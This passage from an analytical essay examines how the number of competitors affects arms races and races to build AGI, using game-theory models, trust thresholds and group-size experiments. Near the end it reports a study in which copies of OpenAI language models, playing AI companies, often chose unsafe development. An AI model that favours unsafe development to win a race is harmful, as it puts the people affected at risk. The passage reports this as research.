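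They also identify a *critical market size*, below which firms expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above it, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

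A simplified example, not their model, shows how both results can arise. Suppose n firms share a total budget of 1 equally. A firm's chance of building AGI first is its share of all spending on speed, and the probability that its AGI is safe equals its spending on safety. A firm gets 4 if it builds a safe AGI, 0 if a rival does, and −1 if anyone's AGI causes a disaster.

Let v be each firm's spending on speed and p its spending on safety. Moving a small amount ε from safety to speed raises a firm's chance of winning by ε(n − 1)/(n²v). All else equal, winning is worth 4p more than losing, because the risk of disaster is the same whoever wins. But if the firm does win, its AGI is less safe by ε, which costs it 5ε, since it loses the 4 and suffers the −1. This happens with probability 1/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

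v/p = 0.8 × (n − 1)/n

so firms spend more on speed relative to safety when they have more rivals.

| Firms | Budget of each | Share of budget spent on speed | Chance that the winner's AGI is safe | Winner's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 29% | 36% | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 35% | 22% | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 38% | 16% | −0.22 |

The critical size in this example lies between three and four firms. With four, even the winner can expect to lose by building AGI, but no firm gains by dropping out. A firm that spent nothing on speed while the others raced would expect a payoff of −0.84, compared with −0.69 if it raced too.

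Most of the added danger comes directly from the smaller budgets. If four firms divided their money between speed and safety in the same way as two do, the winner's AGI would be safe 18% of the time, half the figure for two firms. The stronger incentive to race lowers it only from 18% to 16%. The example assumes each firm pays for its own safety work and shares none of it. Splitting the industry would do less harm if firms could use each other's results.

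In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources for every firm always bring AGI sooner, but they make it safer only if the number of firms is below the critical size. Above that size, they make it more dangerous. The simplified example doesn't reproduce this result. If the result holds, a limit on computing power could make a race between two developers more dangerous but a crowded race safer. A policy tested only in a two-player model might therefore have the opposite effect in a race among many.

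Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, models a "suicide region" in which even two countries race for a prize with a negative expected value. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a small number of competitors avoids this outcome because firms choose how much to spend on safety, and when there are few of them they spend enough to make AGI worth having. Tan instead takes the chance of a safe system as given. Tan's proposed remedy is to make whoever deploys AGI bear more of the losses from ruin, so that waiting becomes worthwhile again, and it does not depend on reducing the number of competitors.

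### Newcomers with their own resources

A country that joins an arms race usually brings its own budget. A rare case closer to dividing a fixed pool is the break-up of the Soviet Union, which left its nuclear arsenal on the territory of four states. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the usual case, with AI labs as the competitors. Each lab has its own computing power, which a new lab does not reduce, and chooses what share of it to use for making AI more capable.

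Slowing down gives safety research more time but delays a lab's profits and lowers its chance of winning a commercial prize. Gan calls the reduction in hazard that would persuade a lab to accept one more month of delay its *hurdle*. With N labs, and a prize worth three times what each lab will have even if it doesn't win, the hurdle in percent per month is

0.25N + 7.5 × (N − 1) × 3/(3 + N)

The first term reflects what a lab loses by waiting for profits. It grows with N because Gan assumes that the total hazard at any given speed is the same whatever the number of labs, so each lab causes 1/N of it and takes only that share into account. The second term reflects the prize. A lab that speeds up takes some of its rivals' chances of winning, and it can take more when it has more rivals. The coefficient of 7.5 measures how strongly an earlier arrival improves a lab's chances.

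| Labs | Hurdle (% per month) | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Months to AI that surpasses human scientists | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

Time is measured from the point when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the coefficient of 7.5 so that three labs would match it. These levels are therefore assumptions, but the model adds the direction and rough size of the change when a lab enters or leaves. If a binding rule set the same speed for every lab to maximize their joint payoff, the hurdle would be 0.25% per month for any number of labs, since no lab could gain on another.

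The pattern changes if each lab adds a fixed amount of hazard, since a lab's share of responsibility for its own hazard then no longer shrinks as others join. Gan's formula for this case gives hurdles of 7.5% per month for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. The incentive to race peaks at three labs and then declines because each lab's chance of winning falls. In Gan's calculations, the total chance of catastrophe still rises from one lab to five because there are more sources of danger. A fourth lab can therefore raise the total risk even though it makes the other three slightly more careful.

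The number of labs also affects how the others respond when one slows down alone. According to the Harris School's article, a firm that convincingly commits to moving more cautiously should lead its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, this happens only if the prize is large enough. If all N labs start at the same speed and one slows down slightly, the others also slow down if the prize, divided by what each lab will have without it, is greater than N(N − 2), and speed up if it is smaller.

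For two labs this threshold is 0, so any prize is large enough. It is 3 for three labs, 8 for four and 80 for ten. If the prize is worth five times what each lab already has, one lab's restraint would slow its rivals in a race of two or three labs but speed them up in a race of four. A two-player model can't show this reversal, because in it the rival always slows down.

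## How much trust does restraint need as the number of countries grows?

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, trust makes no difference, because arming is the better choice even for a country that is certain its rivals won't arm. Trust can affect a model's predictions only if the model uses a different game. That game could be a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but there fear of retaliation restrains countries. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, Kydd (2007) defines trust as the belief that another state would rather return cooperation than exploit it. That belief matters in a stag hunt, where a country prefers not to arm if the others don't.

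### The threshold for two countries and for ten

Let p be A's trust in B, meaning the probability that B will refrain if B expects restraint in return. Assume for now that B does expect it. A's expected payoff is then pR + (1 − p)S if it refrains and pT + (1 − p)P if it arms. Refraining is at least as good if

p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S)

The left side is what A gains by joining in B's restraint, and the right side is what A loses by refraining alone, each multiplied by its probability. In a prisoner's dilemma R − T is negative, so no value of p satisfies the inequality. In a stag hunt, it gives a threshold:

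p ≥ (P − S)/((R − T) + (P − S))

With R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, A loses 2 by refraining if its rival arms and gains 1 by refraining if its rival also refrains, so A needs trust of at least 2/3. The RAND model of a race to AGI has the same threshold when the cost of haste, c, is 3. The threshold rises with the harm that an armed rival can do. If S were −18, A would need trust of 95%, although both countries would still like mutual restraint best.

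Now suppose that n countries are considering a ban that a single armed country would ruin. A country that refrains gets 4 if all the others refrain and 0 otherwise, while one that arms gets 3 if all the others refrain and 2 otherwise. A now needs a 2/3 chance that all its rivals will refrain. If it trusts each of them equally and their choices are independent, that chance is p multiplied by itself n − 1 times, so the threshold is

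p ≥ (2/3)^(1/(n − 1))

| Countries | Trust needed in each rival | Chance that all rivals refrain if trust in each is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.39 |

The last column falls exponentially, which supports part of the claim that cooperation decays exponentially as the number of countries grows. But each country's decision switches abruptly from refraining to arming. With trust of 0.9 in each rival, A would refrain in a group of four, where the chance that all three rivals refrain is 0.73. It would arm in a group of five, where the chance that all four refrain is just below the 2/3 it needs.

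The doubt that A can tolerate about each rival is roughly inversely proportional to the number of rivals. It falls from 33% with one rival to about 10% with four and 4% with nine. The three-country race to AGI, with the lottery rule and c = 3, fits this pattern, because each country needs trust of 0.82 in each of the other two and so can tolerate about 18% doubt about each.

### Three assumptions behind the exponential

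The rise in required trust from 0.67 to 0.96 depends on the assumption that the ban fails if even one country arms. If the race is instead a sum of two-player stag hunts, each with the payoffs above, A's expected gain from refraining is the sum of its expected gains from each pair. That sum is positive whenever A's average trust in its rivals is above 2/3, whether there are two countries or ten. The pairwise reduction therefore gives the right threshold for that race, but one that is much too low for the all-or-nothing ban.

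Many agreements lie between these extremes. Suppose there are five countries, and A gets the same payoffs as before except that three of its four rivals are enough to make restraint work. With trust of 0.8 in each, the chance that at least three refrain is

0.8⁴ + 4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.82

The chance that all four refrain is only 0.41. Tolerating one violator lowers the trust needed from 0.90 to 0.71, almost as low as the level two countries need. This works only if A still prefers to refrain even when the agreement could succeed without A. If A would rather be the one violator, T exceeds R and the game is no longer a stag hunt.

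The third assumption is that the rivals' choices are independent. Suppose A trusts each of four rivals at 0.9, and expects them to arm only if a technical breakthrough leads all four to do so. The chance that all refrain is then 0.9, and it would be the same with any number of rivals. If the breakthrough has a 6% chance of happening and the rest of A's doubt is about each country separately, the chance that all refrain is 0.79, compared with 0.66 when all the doubts are independent. An analyst who knows only that trust in each rival is 0.9 can conclude only that the chance is between 0.6, if no two rivals would ever arm at the same time, and 0.9.

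When an agreement can survive one violator, a common cause behind rivals' choices helps less and can even lower the chance that the agreement holds. With trust of 0.8 in each of four rivals, the chance that at least three refrain is 0.82 if they choose independently but 0.80 if they all act alike, because then either none of them violates the agreement or all four do.

Whether it is more realistic to treat doubts about other governments as independent or shared depends on the source of the doubt. The economists Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, think independence is a reasonable assumption for much of what drives a government to arm. Their examples include the prestige a leader would enjoy, the need to please a domestic constituency, and access to expertise and fissile material from the former Soviet Union. A new technology that favours attackers would create shared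 doubt, because it would give every government a reason to arm.

### How a small doubt can spread

The thresholds above assume that a peaceful rival refrains from arming because it expects others to do the same. But B may arm even if it has no wish to exploit anyone, because it is unsure whether it can trust A or whether A trusts B. With three countries, A also has to consider whether B trusts C.

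Baliga and Sjöström model two countries that decide simultaneously whether to build a new weapon. Only the country itself knows its cost of building, c, which can include political and moral costs. A country that builds alone gains μ before paying the cost, and one that refrains alone loses d. The four payoffs are T = μ − c, R = 0, P = −c and S = −d. If c is below μ, arming dominates. Otherwise the country has the preferences of a stag hunt, and the threshold becomes (d − c)/(d − μ).

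Suppose that d is 10, μ is 0.4, and a country's cost of arming is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. Every country then arms, although only the 5% with costs below 0.4 would do so whatever their rival did. That includes the most reluctant country, with a cost of 8, which would refrain if it thought its rival had just a 21% chance of refraining.

The reason is that each country's decision depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to arm. Since there is a 5% chance that the rival always arms, a country will also arm if its cost is below 0.88. This raises the share of countries that arm to 11%. Facing an 11% chance of an armed rival, countries with costs up to about 1.46 also arm, and the share rises to 18%. Further rounds take it to 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82% and finally 100%. Each government works through all these steps before it makes its single choice, so the result doesn't depend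 on anyone being irrational. Robert Jervis, whose 1978 account of the security dilemma also used a stag hunt, had suggested that spirals occur partly because governments don't understand them.

The distribution of costs determines whether the spread stops. Let F(c) be the share of countries with costs of c or less. Baliga and Sjöström prove that if F(c) × d is at least c for every possible cost, which they call the *multiplier condition*, universal arming is the only equilibrium, however small μ is. The condition fails when countries with fairly low costs are rare. Suppose that 5% of countries still have costs below 0.4 but the other 95% have costs spread evenly between 4 and 8. A country with a cost of 4 arms only if the chance of facing an armed rival is at least 37.5%. If the other 95% all refrain, that chance is 5%, so none of them has a reason to arm.

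Adding countries can restart the spread of arming. Baliga and Sjöström's model has only two countries, but suppose that a larger group has these same costs, that one armed rival does as much harm as several, and that a country gains μ only if no other country is armed. With ten countries, the chance that at least one of a country's nine rivals always arms is 37.0%, just too low to make the peaceful countries arm. With eleven countries, it is 40.1%, high enough that the peaceful countries with the lowest costs arm too. This leads others to arm, and the share of countries arming rises from 5% to 11%, then to 76% and then to 100%, even though initial trust in each rival was 95%, the same as in the group of ten.

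Arming spreads between two countries only if each is uncertain about the other's cost. If B's cost were known and not very low, A could predict that B would refrain as long as A was likely to, and there would be an equilibrium in which both usually refrained. One open government can therefore calm a race between two countries, but in a group of ten, the other nine would still have to worry about one another.

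The result also depends on large differences between countries. If everybody knew that almost all countries had costs close to 6, the multiplier condition would fail and restraint would be an equilibrium again. Restraint can also fail when countries' doubts have a common cause. Baliga and Sjöström contrast their model with a 1993 model by Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme, in which each player observes their common payoffs with a small error. Under certain conditions, each player then picks the move that would be better if its rival were equally likely to refrain or arm. In the stag hunt with a threshold of 2/3, that move is to arm.

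### When talk helps

Almost all the countries in Baliga and Sjöström's model would prefer mutual restraint and could tell each other so, but every country, including one that plans to arm, wants its rival to refrain and therefore has a reason to sound peaceful. A rule that peaceful countries say "dove" and aggressive ones say "hawk" would break down because saying "hawk" would provoke a country's rival into arming, so an aggressive country would do better to lie.

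Baliga and Sjöström find a more complicated rule that works, even though messages cost nothing and bind nobody. It divides countries into three groups by cost:

- *Normal* countries have high costs, and nearly all countries belong to this group. They say "dove" and mean it.
- *Very tough* countries have the lowest costs. They also say "dove", but they arm anyway.
- *Fairly tough* countries are in between. They say "hawk", although they would refrain if they were sure of their rival.

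If both countries say "hawk", neither arms. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both arm. If both say "dove", normal countries refrain and very tough ones arm.

No country gains by breaking the rule. A normal country that said "hawk" would get into more arms races, and a very tough one would lose its chance to arm against a trusting rival. A fairly tough country mainly wants to avoid refraining while its rival arms, and saying "hawk" guarantees that both will make the same move.

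Fear would otherwise spread from the very tough countries to the normal ones through the fairly tough ones. Once the fairly tough countries have identified themselves, a normal country that hears "dove" knows that its rival is either very tough or, more likely, normal. If countries that always arm are rare enough, talk can cut the probability of an arms race from 1 to almost 0, whereas it would have no effect in a prisoner's dilemma.

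Baliga and Sjöström find historical examples of all three negotiating styles. They describe Britain as a sincere dove in 1912, when Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for the following year and Germany responded as a hawk. They treat Hitler as an insincere dove in 1935, when he agreed to limit the German fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's but did not intend to respect the limit. They call Reagan a hawk who later concluded successful arms control talks. This case fits the model less well. In the model, a hawk and a dove end up in a race, but by the time of the 1987 missile treaty Reagan was facing a conciliatory Soviet leader.

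Talk may also work less well in larger groups. If ten countries followed the same rule, one hawk among nine doves would presumably lead all ten to arm. If each country had a 5% chance of being fairly tough, mixed messages would occur about 10% of the time with two countries and 40% with ten.

### Reassurance by taking a risk

A government can also try to prove its intentions by doing something that an aggressive government would not do. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) models states that are unsure whether a rival is trustworthy and can send *costly signals* before the main decision. Its central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will.

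An example shows why, using payoffs that are not Kydd's. A *security seeker* has the stag hunt payoffs used above (R = 4, T = 3, P = 2, S = 0). An *expansionist* has R and T swapped (R = 3, T = 4), which makes arming its dominant strategy. Country A is a security seeker and thinks there is a 50% chance that country B is one too. This is below the 2/3 needed for restraint, so A would arm in a single round.

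Suppose we add an earlier round with stakes w times those of the main round. Security seekers refrain in it, and refrain again in the main round only if everybody refrained the first time. If w is very small, an expansionist will refrain at first to win A's trust and then arm. It stops bluffing when w is at least 0.67, because the risk of refraining alone in the first round is then too great. A security seeker will take that risk for any w up to 2, because it hopes to gain lasting restraint. The first round therefore separates the two types only when w is between 0.67 and 2.

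The same calculation works for a larger group if one armed country still ruins restraint for everybody. In the table, each country believes that every rival has a 50% chance of being a security seeker.

| Rivals | Chance that all are security seekers | Smallest first step that stops bluffing | Largest that a security seeker would risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.29 | 0.40 |
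| 4 | 6% | 0.065 | 0.069 |

In theory, there is always some first step that works, but with four rivals a government would have to judge its size almost perfectly. Even then, restraint would follow only 6% of the time, when all four rivals really were security seekers, because a signal can reveal that a rival is trustworthy but can't change its motives.

In a laboratory experiment, Yoder and Haynes (2020) had people play Kydd's model of the security dilemma and found strong support for its predictions about the direction of signals' effects.

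Kydd's historical example is Mikhail Gorbachev. His dramatic, often unilateral steps to withdraw from confrontation in Europe eventually reassured even very suspicious Western observers, because an expansionist leader would probably not have taken them. Such signals are better called risky than costly, because a state that refrains first loses nothing if its rival also refrains.

Real signals also have several audiences. Giving up weapons may reassure a rival but alarm an ally that depended on them. NATO's enlargement after the Cold War built trust with the eastern European states that joined but damaged trust with Russia. A two-player model can represent only one of these reactions.

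Kydd's book includes a model with more than two states, in which a dominant state can help the others cooperate, but only if they trust it enough. Kydd applies this to the first decade of the Cold War, when the United States had to reassure western European governments about their defence and about German rearmament. One possible reading is that a trusted leader makes the multiplication of doubts less important. If the leader could fully protect each member from a breach by another, a member of a group of ten would need to trust only the leader at 0.67, rather than each of nine countries at 0.96, but cooperation would then depend entirely on the leader.

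Stability may not require trust. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, points out that Kydd's models allow only one round of arming, so weapons cannot accumulate. In Fearon's own model, two states can add one unit of arms in each period, and an attacker wins if it has at least m times as many arms as the defender. If the states are patient and value conquest enough, they build up to the lowest level at which neither could win by secretly adding one more unit, and then they stop, even if neither believes in the other's good intentions. They stop at one unit each when m is 3 and at three units each when m is 1.5.

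This kind of security is harder to reach in a group if each country fears a joint attack by all the others. With m = 3, three countries would need three units each before any of them could withstand a sudden increase by the other two. Four equally armed countries could never build enough, because any three of them would together always have at least three times the forces of the fourth. Each country would again have to trust at least that the other three would not unite against it.

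### Did the superpowers misread each other?

These models take a country's trust as given, but its beliefs about its rivals may be wrong. Plous describes the Cold War as a "perceptual dilemma", in which each superpower most prefers mutual disarmament but believes that the other most prefers to be the only one armed. Each is a security seeker that mistakes its rival for an expansionist. Its trust in the rival is therefore close to zero, so it arms, which seems to confirm the rival's fears. Ending such a race would require changing beliefs rather than payoffs.

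Plous's evidence has two weaknesses. The Soviet answers came from stand-ins, and American senators had good reason to say they favoured mutual disarmament whether or not they did. Plous also used political declarations, which are cheap talk in Baliga and Sjöström's sense. Among outsiders, Australian parliamentarians, businesspeople, soldiers and peace campaigners more often saw the superpowers' relationship as an ordinary prisoner's dilemma than as a perceptual dilemma.

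According to Kydd, Cold War suspicions were mostly well founded because the Soviet Union did not deserve to be trusted. This contradicts the view that two peaceful powers misunderstood each other from the start. Kydd's claim is easier to reconcile with Plous's 1980s survey if Soviet aims changed, and his account of Gorbachev suggests they had changed by the end of that decade. A government can therefore be right to distrust a rival for many years and then be slow to notice that the rival has changed.

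Governments can also be right about what their rivals want but wrong about what they have done. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025) treats mistakes about motives and mistakes about actions as separate problems. In its analysis, the two sides can still eventually cooperate when misperceptions are public, but private ones can trap them in conflict. If A arms because it wrongly thinks that B has armed, A's new weapons look like aggression to B unless B knows about the mistake.

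As the number of countries grows, it becomes much more likely that at least one, relying on its own information, will misjudge another's behaviour. Two countries make two judgements about each other, while ten make 90. If each judgement has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is about 2% with two countries and 60% with ten. The 60% figure doesn't apply if shared inspections give all ten the same information, because their mistakes are then no longer independent.

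## What happens in experiments when the group grows?

In theory, adding countries can make restraint harder, easier or neither, depending on how the payoffs change with the number of countries. Experimenters who compare groups of different sizes must also choose how the payoffs change, because they cannot keep them all equal. Suppose that in a group of three, each person who cooperates gives 10 cents to each of the other two. In a group of nine, the experimenter can keep the gift at 10 cents per person, which raises the total from 20 cents to 80, or keep the total at 20 cents, which cuts each person's gift to 2.5 cents. The results depend a good deal on which quantity is kept fixed.

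### Prisoner's dilemmas

By 1980, according to Dawes, everyone who had compared dilemmas with different numbers of players had concluded that larger groups cooperate less. Some of the comparisons were loose. Two teams saw low cooperation in their three-person and six-person games and judged it lower than in comparable two-person games. Gerald Marwell and David Schmitt (1972) compared groups of two and three more carefully. Defecting brought the same gain at both sizes, but a cooperator gave twice as much to the other player in a pair as to each of the other two in a trio. Dawes regrets this mismatch. Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2013), in *Cooperation in Small Groups*, count it as a proper control because the total benefit of cooperating was the same at both sizes.

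In *Group Size and Cooperation*, Hamburger, Guyer and Fox (1975) designed a family of games in which people in groups of different sizes chose between alternatives with the same expected value in money. Groups of three cooperated markedly more than groups of seven.

The effect of group size could reverse, however, depending on the payoff rule. Bonacich, Shure and colleagues (1976), in *Cooperation and Group Size in the N-Person Prisoners' Dilemma*, listed nine ways in which payoffs can vary with group size and tested three of them on 90 students in groups of three, six and nine. Cooperation rose with size under one rule, as they had predicted, but fell under the other two, which they had not predicted. According to Nosenzo and colleagues, the total benefit of cooperating grew with the group under the rule that produced the rise. But according to Dawes, in one of the games where cooperation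 fell, each cooperator gave every other player the same amount at all three sizes, so the total benefit would have grown there too. If both descriptions are right, a growing total benefit is not enough by itself to make larger groups cooperate more.

One explanation Bonacich and colleagues offered for the falls was that each person's choice conveys less information in a larger group. *Group Size and Others' Strategy in an N-Person Game* (Fox and Guyer, 1977) supports this explanation. In the experiment, 48 men played 200 rounds with either two or eleven partners, all of them stooges who followed a cooperative or an uncooperative plan. Men with two partners adjusted to what the partners did, while men with eleven were relatively unaffected by it. This is a problem for any theory in which fear of retaliation keeps countries from arming, since that fear requires each country to respond to the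 others.

*Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025) is the most useful test of the two-player model, comparing groups of two, three, four, six and nine. Each player's payoff is the average of what they would have earned in separate two-player games against each of the others, so the pairwise reduction is exact. In the basic version, everyone gets 14 points if all cooperate and 10 if all defect, while a lone defector gets 18 and a lone cooperator 6. The lowest discount factor that can sustain cooperation is (18 − 14)/(18 − 10) = 0.5 at every size. Players could change their move at any moment, and each game ended at a random time, after 60 seconds on average.

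Cooperation still fell as the groups grew. Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute this to *strategic uncertainty*, doubt about whether the others will try to cooperate at all. A calculation with their payoffs shows why this doubt matters more in larger groups. Suppose the game has separate rounds, the discount factor is 0.9, and everyone who cooperates at first uses the grim trigger. A player loses 4 points by cooperating in the first round, whatever the others do. If all the others cooperate too, the player gains 4 points in every later round, worth 36 points in total after discounting. If even one of them defects, the player gains nothing. Cooperating is worthwhile if the chance that all the others will cooperate is at least 4/36, or 1/9.

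| Players | Lowest discount factor that can sustain cooperation | Trust needed in each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.76 |

An analyst who split this race into pairs would get every payoff right and still expect too much restraint from nine players.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann also tried a higher payoff for defecting alone and a lower one for cooperating alone, and found that group size mattered less under the payoffs that produced less cooperation to begin with. When they let players choose any level between full cooperation and full defection, cooperation dropped sharply. Conflict escalated, although they had thought that players might use the intermediate levels to build up cooperation step by step. Governments usually have such levels too, because they can build a few missiles instead of none or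 hundreds.

### Public goods games

In a *public goods game*, each member of a group divides some tokens between a private account and a shared one. A token in the private account is worth 1 to its owner. A token in the shared account is worth a smaller amount, such as 0.75, to every member, including the contributor. The game has the same structure as Zagare's race, with contributing a token equivalent to refraining. The return to each member is r/n, where r is the benefit-cost ratio and n is the number of players.

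*Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (1988), by Mark Isaac and James Walker, set the pattern for later tests by comparing groups of four and ten with returns of 0.3 and 0.75. Larger groups contributed more at the low return, but size made little difference at the high return. Groups of ten at the low return and groups of four at the high return have the same r, since 10 × 0.3 and 4 × 0.75 both equal 3. In that comparison the larger groups contributed less, as Olson's argument about shrinking shares predicts.

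Nosenzo and colleagues added groups of two and three. They recruited 364 students at the University of Nottingham, placed them in anonymous groups that stayed together for ten rounds, and gave each student 20 tokens per round. The table sets their results beside the lowest discount factor that would sustain restraint in Zagare's race with the same r and n. (The students played a fixed number of rounds, so the thresholds are only a rough guide.)

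| Return to each member | Players | r | Lowest discount factor | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 | 0.78 | 11% |
| 0.3 | 8 | 2.4 | 0.33 | 23% |
| 0.75 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 72% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 2.25 | 0.17 | 55% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 3 | 0.11 | 65% |
| 0.75 | 8 | 6 | 0.05 | 49% |

When the return is held constant, the total benefit grows in proportion to group size, so in theory restraint should get easier. This happened at the low return, but at the high return groups of eight contributed much less than pairs, even though the threshold fell from 0.33 to 0.05. The threshold also predicts poorly across the two returns. Pairs with the high return contributed three times as much as groups of eight with the low return, although the threshold is 0.33 for both. The two cases differ in the immediate loss from contributing a token, which is 0.25 for the pairs and 0.70 for the groups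 of eight.

Groups of three (r = 2.25) contributed 55%, while groups of eight with nearly the same r (2.4) contributed 23%. This result agrees with Isaac and Walker's comparison. Of the comparisons, this one is closest to an arms race in which newcomers share a benefit of fixed size.

At the high return, group size had no clear effect on first-round contributions, which were between 71% and 77% in groups of every size. After that, contributions in pairs stayed fairly steady until the last round, while those in larger groups declined, fastest in groups of eight. Marwell and Schmitt had suggested a "bad apple" explanation that would produce this pattern. Under this explanation, many people cooperate only as long as everyone else does, so one determined defector is enough to make cooperation break down. If a tenth of all people are determined defectors, 19% of pairs contain at least one, compared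 with 57% of groups of eight.

Groups of four contributed more than groups of three, an exception to the decline that could easily be due to chance. Chance is a serious problem in this literature because people who play together influence each other, so their choices aren't independent. Nosenzo and colleagues point out that one earlier study recorded 2,100 choices but had only 13 independent groups. Datasets of pairs of countries have a similar problem, since they can count one war many times.

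Most earlier public goods experiments had found that larger groups contribute slightly more. Nearly all of them used groups of at least four, so they could not show how a pair differs from a trio. Martínez-Martínez and Normann cite a later experiment with 1,110 people in groups of 10, 40 and 100, which also found that larger groups contribute more, but groups that large are of little use for studying races among a handful of powers.

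### When one holdout is enough

In a stag hunt, the theory predicts that size matters because each additional player is one more person to trust. John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil provided the classic test in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). Each player chose a whole number from 1 to 7. A player's payoff in dollars was

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest number that anyone chose) − 0.10 × (own number)

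Each player got $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 got $0.10. Every outcome in which all players choose the same number is an equilibrium, and every player prefers the one at 7.

In groups of 14 to 16 students, the lowest number fell to 1 within a few rounds and never recovered. When the same two people played together repeatedly, most pairs reached 7 and stayed there.

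The formula for trust in an all-or-nothing ban fits both outcomes. If the only choices were 1 and 7, choosing 7 would be worthwhile if there were at least a 1/2 chance that all the others would choose it. A player in a pair would need trust of at least 0.50 in the other player, but a player in a group of 15 would need at least 0.95 in each of the others. Few people would trust 14 strangers that much. This experiment shows the largest difference between small and large groups of all the experiments on group size, and it is also the one where a single player can do the most damage.

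### Firms that could keep prices high

Economists have studied the same question with imaginary firms. If firms all hold back output to keep prices high, they all earn more, but each could earn still more by selling extra units. Holding back output therefore corresponds to refraining from arming. Without an agreement to hold back, total output should rise with the number of firms. In the simplest textbook market with n firms, total output in equilibrium is n/(n + 1) of the level at which firms earn no profit, or 67% with two firms, 75% with three and 80% with four. The firms' joint profit is highest at 50%. An experimenter therefore has to compare output with the equilibrium for the same number of firms.

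Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler (2004) ran experiments on markets of two to five firms. According to Nosenzo and colleagues' summary, pairs of firms produced less than the equilibrium amount, a sign of *tacit collusion*, or cooperation without explicit agreement. With more firms, this restraint disappeared, and output tended to rise above the equilibrium.

Larger groups also collude less in experiments where firms choose prices. Lawrence Fouraker and Sidney Siegel (1963) used a market whose predicted price is the same for two firms as for three, and found that pairs charged more than groups of three. Henrik Orzen (2008) used a market where theory predicts higher prices with more firms, and found that markets with two firms were more collusive than markets with four. A change in the one-round equilibrium cannot explain either result.

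### Races to build AI

The human experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tests whether people respond to the kind of game they are in, but not the effect of group size, because it always matched people in pairs. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. At the end, the player who had gone further won a prize but could then lose everything. The probability of that loss was the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. A single round is a deadlock. The table gives the expected payoffs over the whole race for players who always make the same choice.

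| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game | Unsafe choices after the first round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109 | 59 | 61 | 5 | Deadlock | 64% |
| 60% | 49 | 59 | 27 | 5 | Stag hunt | 56% |
| 90% | 12 | 59 | 7 | 5 | Stag hunt | 56% |

The race is a prisoner's dilemma only if the maximum risk is between 13.2% and 51.5%, and none of the three versions falls in that range. Above 92.1%, safe development is better whatever the rival does.

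People chose unsafe development somewhat less often in the two stag hunts than in the deadlock, but equally often in both stag hunts. Based on the payoffs, behavior in the two stag hunts should have been very different. At a maximum risk of 60%, a player needs trust of 0.68 before safety is worthwhile, but at 90% the player needs only 0.03. Behavior may have been similar because players were not limited to two fixed strategies. A player who makes one unsafe choice at the start and then copies a safe rival finishes half a step ahead and wins the prize at little risk.

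The best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one, and players who had fallen behind were more likely to take risks. Both patterns suggest that larger races would be more dangerous, since each player in a race of five has more rivals to react to, and more players are not in the lead. But these findings come from exploratory analyses, and nobody has run the experiment with five people.

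In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran a version with three to five companies in each race, all played by copies of the same small OpenAI language model.

| Model | 3 companies | 4 companies | 5 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% unsafe | 27% unsafe | 22% unsafe |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% unsafe | 87% unsafe | 84% unsafe |

Neither model became steadily more or less safe as companies joined. In separate races between two companies, about 14% of GPT-5-nano's choices were unsafe, compared with about 55% of GPT-5.4-nano's. Pham and colleagues did not match these races to the larger ones, so GPT-5.4-nano's much higher rate of unsafe choices with three companies may not be due to the third company. They warn against attributing their results to the number of companies alone.

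One reason for caution is that the companies share a fixed benefit in each round and a fixed prize at the end, so each can expect less as others join. Suppose again that every company either always develops safely or never does. Under the rules, universal safety is an equilibrium only if the maximum risk is at least 51.5% with two companies, 68.5% with three, 77.7% with four and 83.4% with five. At a maximum risk of 60%, two companies are therefore in a stag hunt, while three, four or five are in a prisoner's dilemma. A change in behaviour between two companies and three could be due to the different game, the extra rival or the longer prompt.

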